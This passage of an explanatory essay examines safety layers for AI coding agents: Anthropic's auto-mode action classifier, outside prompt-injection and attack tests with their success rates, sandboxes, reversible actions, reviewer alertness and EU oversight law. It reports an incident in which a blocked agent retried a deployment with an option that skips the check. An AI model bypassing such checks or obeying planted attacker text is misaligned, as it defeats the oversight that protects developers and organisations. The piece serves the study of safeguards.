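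These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the system flags sessions in each mode. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Users also chose their own modes and may have chosen different ones for different work.

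Two outside firms tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but those figures include attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The improvement therefore extended to new attacks, at least of this kind.

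Trajectory Labs tested whether text planted by an attacker could hijack an agent, running each of 72 scenarios ten times. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This shows little about auto mode, because attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models without it. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, with attacks succeeding in 19% of attempts when the model had full access and 5.8% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer checked its actions. The reviewer seems to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, although OpenAI has since released a new version.

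### Sandboxes and reversible actions

A sandbox doesn't depend on recognising danger, so it limits the damage even from a command that looks harmless. The deleted home directories described earlier would have survived if the agent had worked in a sandbox containing only a copy of the project. But a sandbox can't prevent damage the agent does with access it needs for its task. For example, an agent whose job is to email customers can still send the wrong email from inside a sandbox.

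Making actions reversible also reduces the harm from a mistake, even if nothing detects the mistake beforehand. OpenDev logs file changes so that a developer can roll them back, and auto mode allows edits inside a project because version control can undo them. But version control can restore only what someone has saved to it, so Anthropic's classifier now receives information about unsaved changes before a command that could discard them. Nobody can undo a password leak this way, though changing the password may limit the damage.

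If people can undo most mistakes quickly, they have less reason to read prompts about them. If a backup cuts a repair to an hour, reading prompts for 42 hours to prevent that kind of damage, as in the earlier example, is a waste of time. A designer could then show prompts only for irreversible actions, which would make each prompt more informative.

### Keeping reviewers alert

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* collects ways to keep people thinking about the decisions that still need them. Reviewers could write down their own view before they see the agent's, or approve finished work as a whole instead of dozens of small steps. Employers could require breaks, rotate reviewers to other tasks, and choose reviewers who don't benefit when the agent's work is approved. The paper draws on earlier research but doesn't test the full set of these measures on people who supervise agents.

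Planting known errors would probably help most when long runs of harmless prompts have taught reviewers to expect no danger. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the employer makes another 1 in 50 look dangerous, the share that should be rejected rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%. A reviewer whose rejection rate matches that share would then reject about 20 times as many prompts, though not necessarily the right ones. Planted errors also waste reviewers' time and would have to be hard to tell from real ones.

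The paper acknowledges that monitoring reviewers this way is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers might then concentrate on finding the planted errors. People may also dislike systems that make them think harder, which would give them another reason to bypass the protection.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the paper, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against relying on the system too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and intervene. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. An agent that writes ordinary software would probably not count as high-risk.

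The Act protects a person's power to override the AI system, which is different from the power to override a safety layer. A firm could let its staff stop an agent at any moment and still forbid them to turn off the classifier. The paper criticizes such rules for barely addressing whether an overseer can realistically do all this at every decision.

### Distrusting the classifier

People can also distrust and disable a classifier. Unlike a permission prompt, a classifier labels actions as dangerous, and at the assumed rate of 1 dangerous action in 1,000, about five in six of its blocks are wrong. Distrust, which is rare among people answering prompts, could therefore return.

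The developer seldom has to deal with a false block, which may prevent this. The agent receives the block, tries something else and usually finishes the task. But having to deal with blocks gives the agent a reason to get round the protection. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a check stopped an agent from deploying software, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. The agent was attempting a bypass, although it isn't an operator in the sense used here and weariness probably doesn't explain what it did. Auto mode is supposed to block such attempts, and it brings in a person after three blocks in a row.

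Anthropic has added "hard denies", actions the classifier should never approve, mainly sending code or secrets outside the organisation. To go ahead with one, the user has to run the command personally or leave auto mode, which takes a keyboard shortcut in the command-line version. A user who leaves for one upload loses the classifier's protection against everything else until they switch back. The next new session starts in auto mode by default, which limits the damage.

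The opposite risk is that people trust the classifier too much. On the same assumption, about 1 in 5,900 of the actions it allows is dangerous. A developer could work for weeks without a loss or a prompt and start giving the agent riskier jobs. This reliance on the absence of warnings is harder to correct than an air traffic controller's, because the controller can still see the aircraft on the radar.

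Auto mode also moves part of the decision from developers to their employers. An administrator can make it the default or turn it off for a whole organisation. Garner Health, an American company, made it the default for all 550 employees. An administrator who gives in to complaints about the classifier exposes everyone's work, not just that of the developers who lost patience with it. Anthropic could measure how often people give up on the classifier by counting the sessions in which users leave auto mode soon after a block, and how many of those users come back, but its announcement gives neither number.
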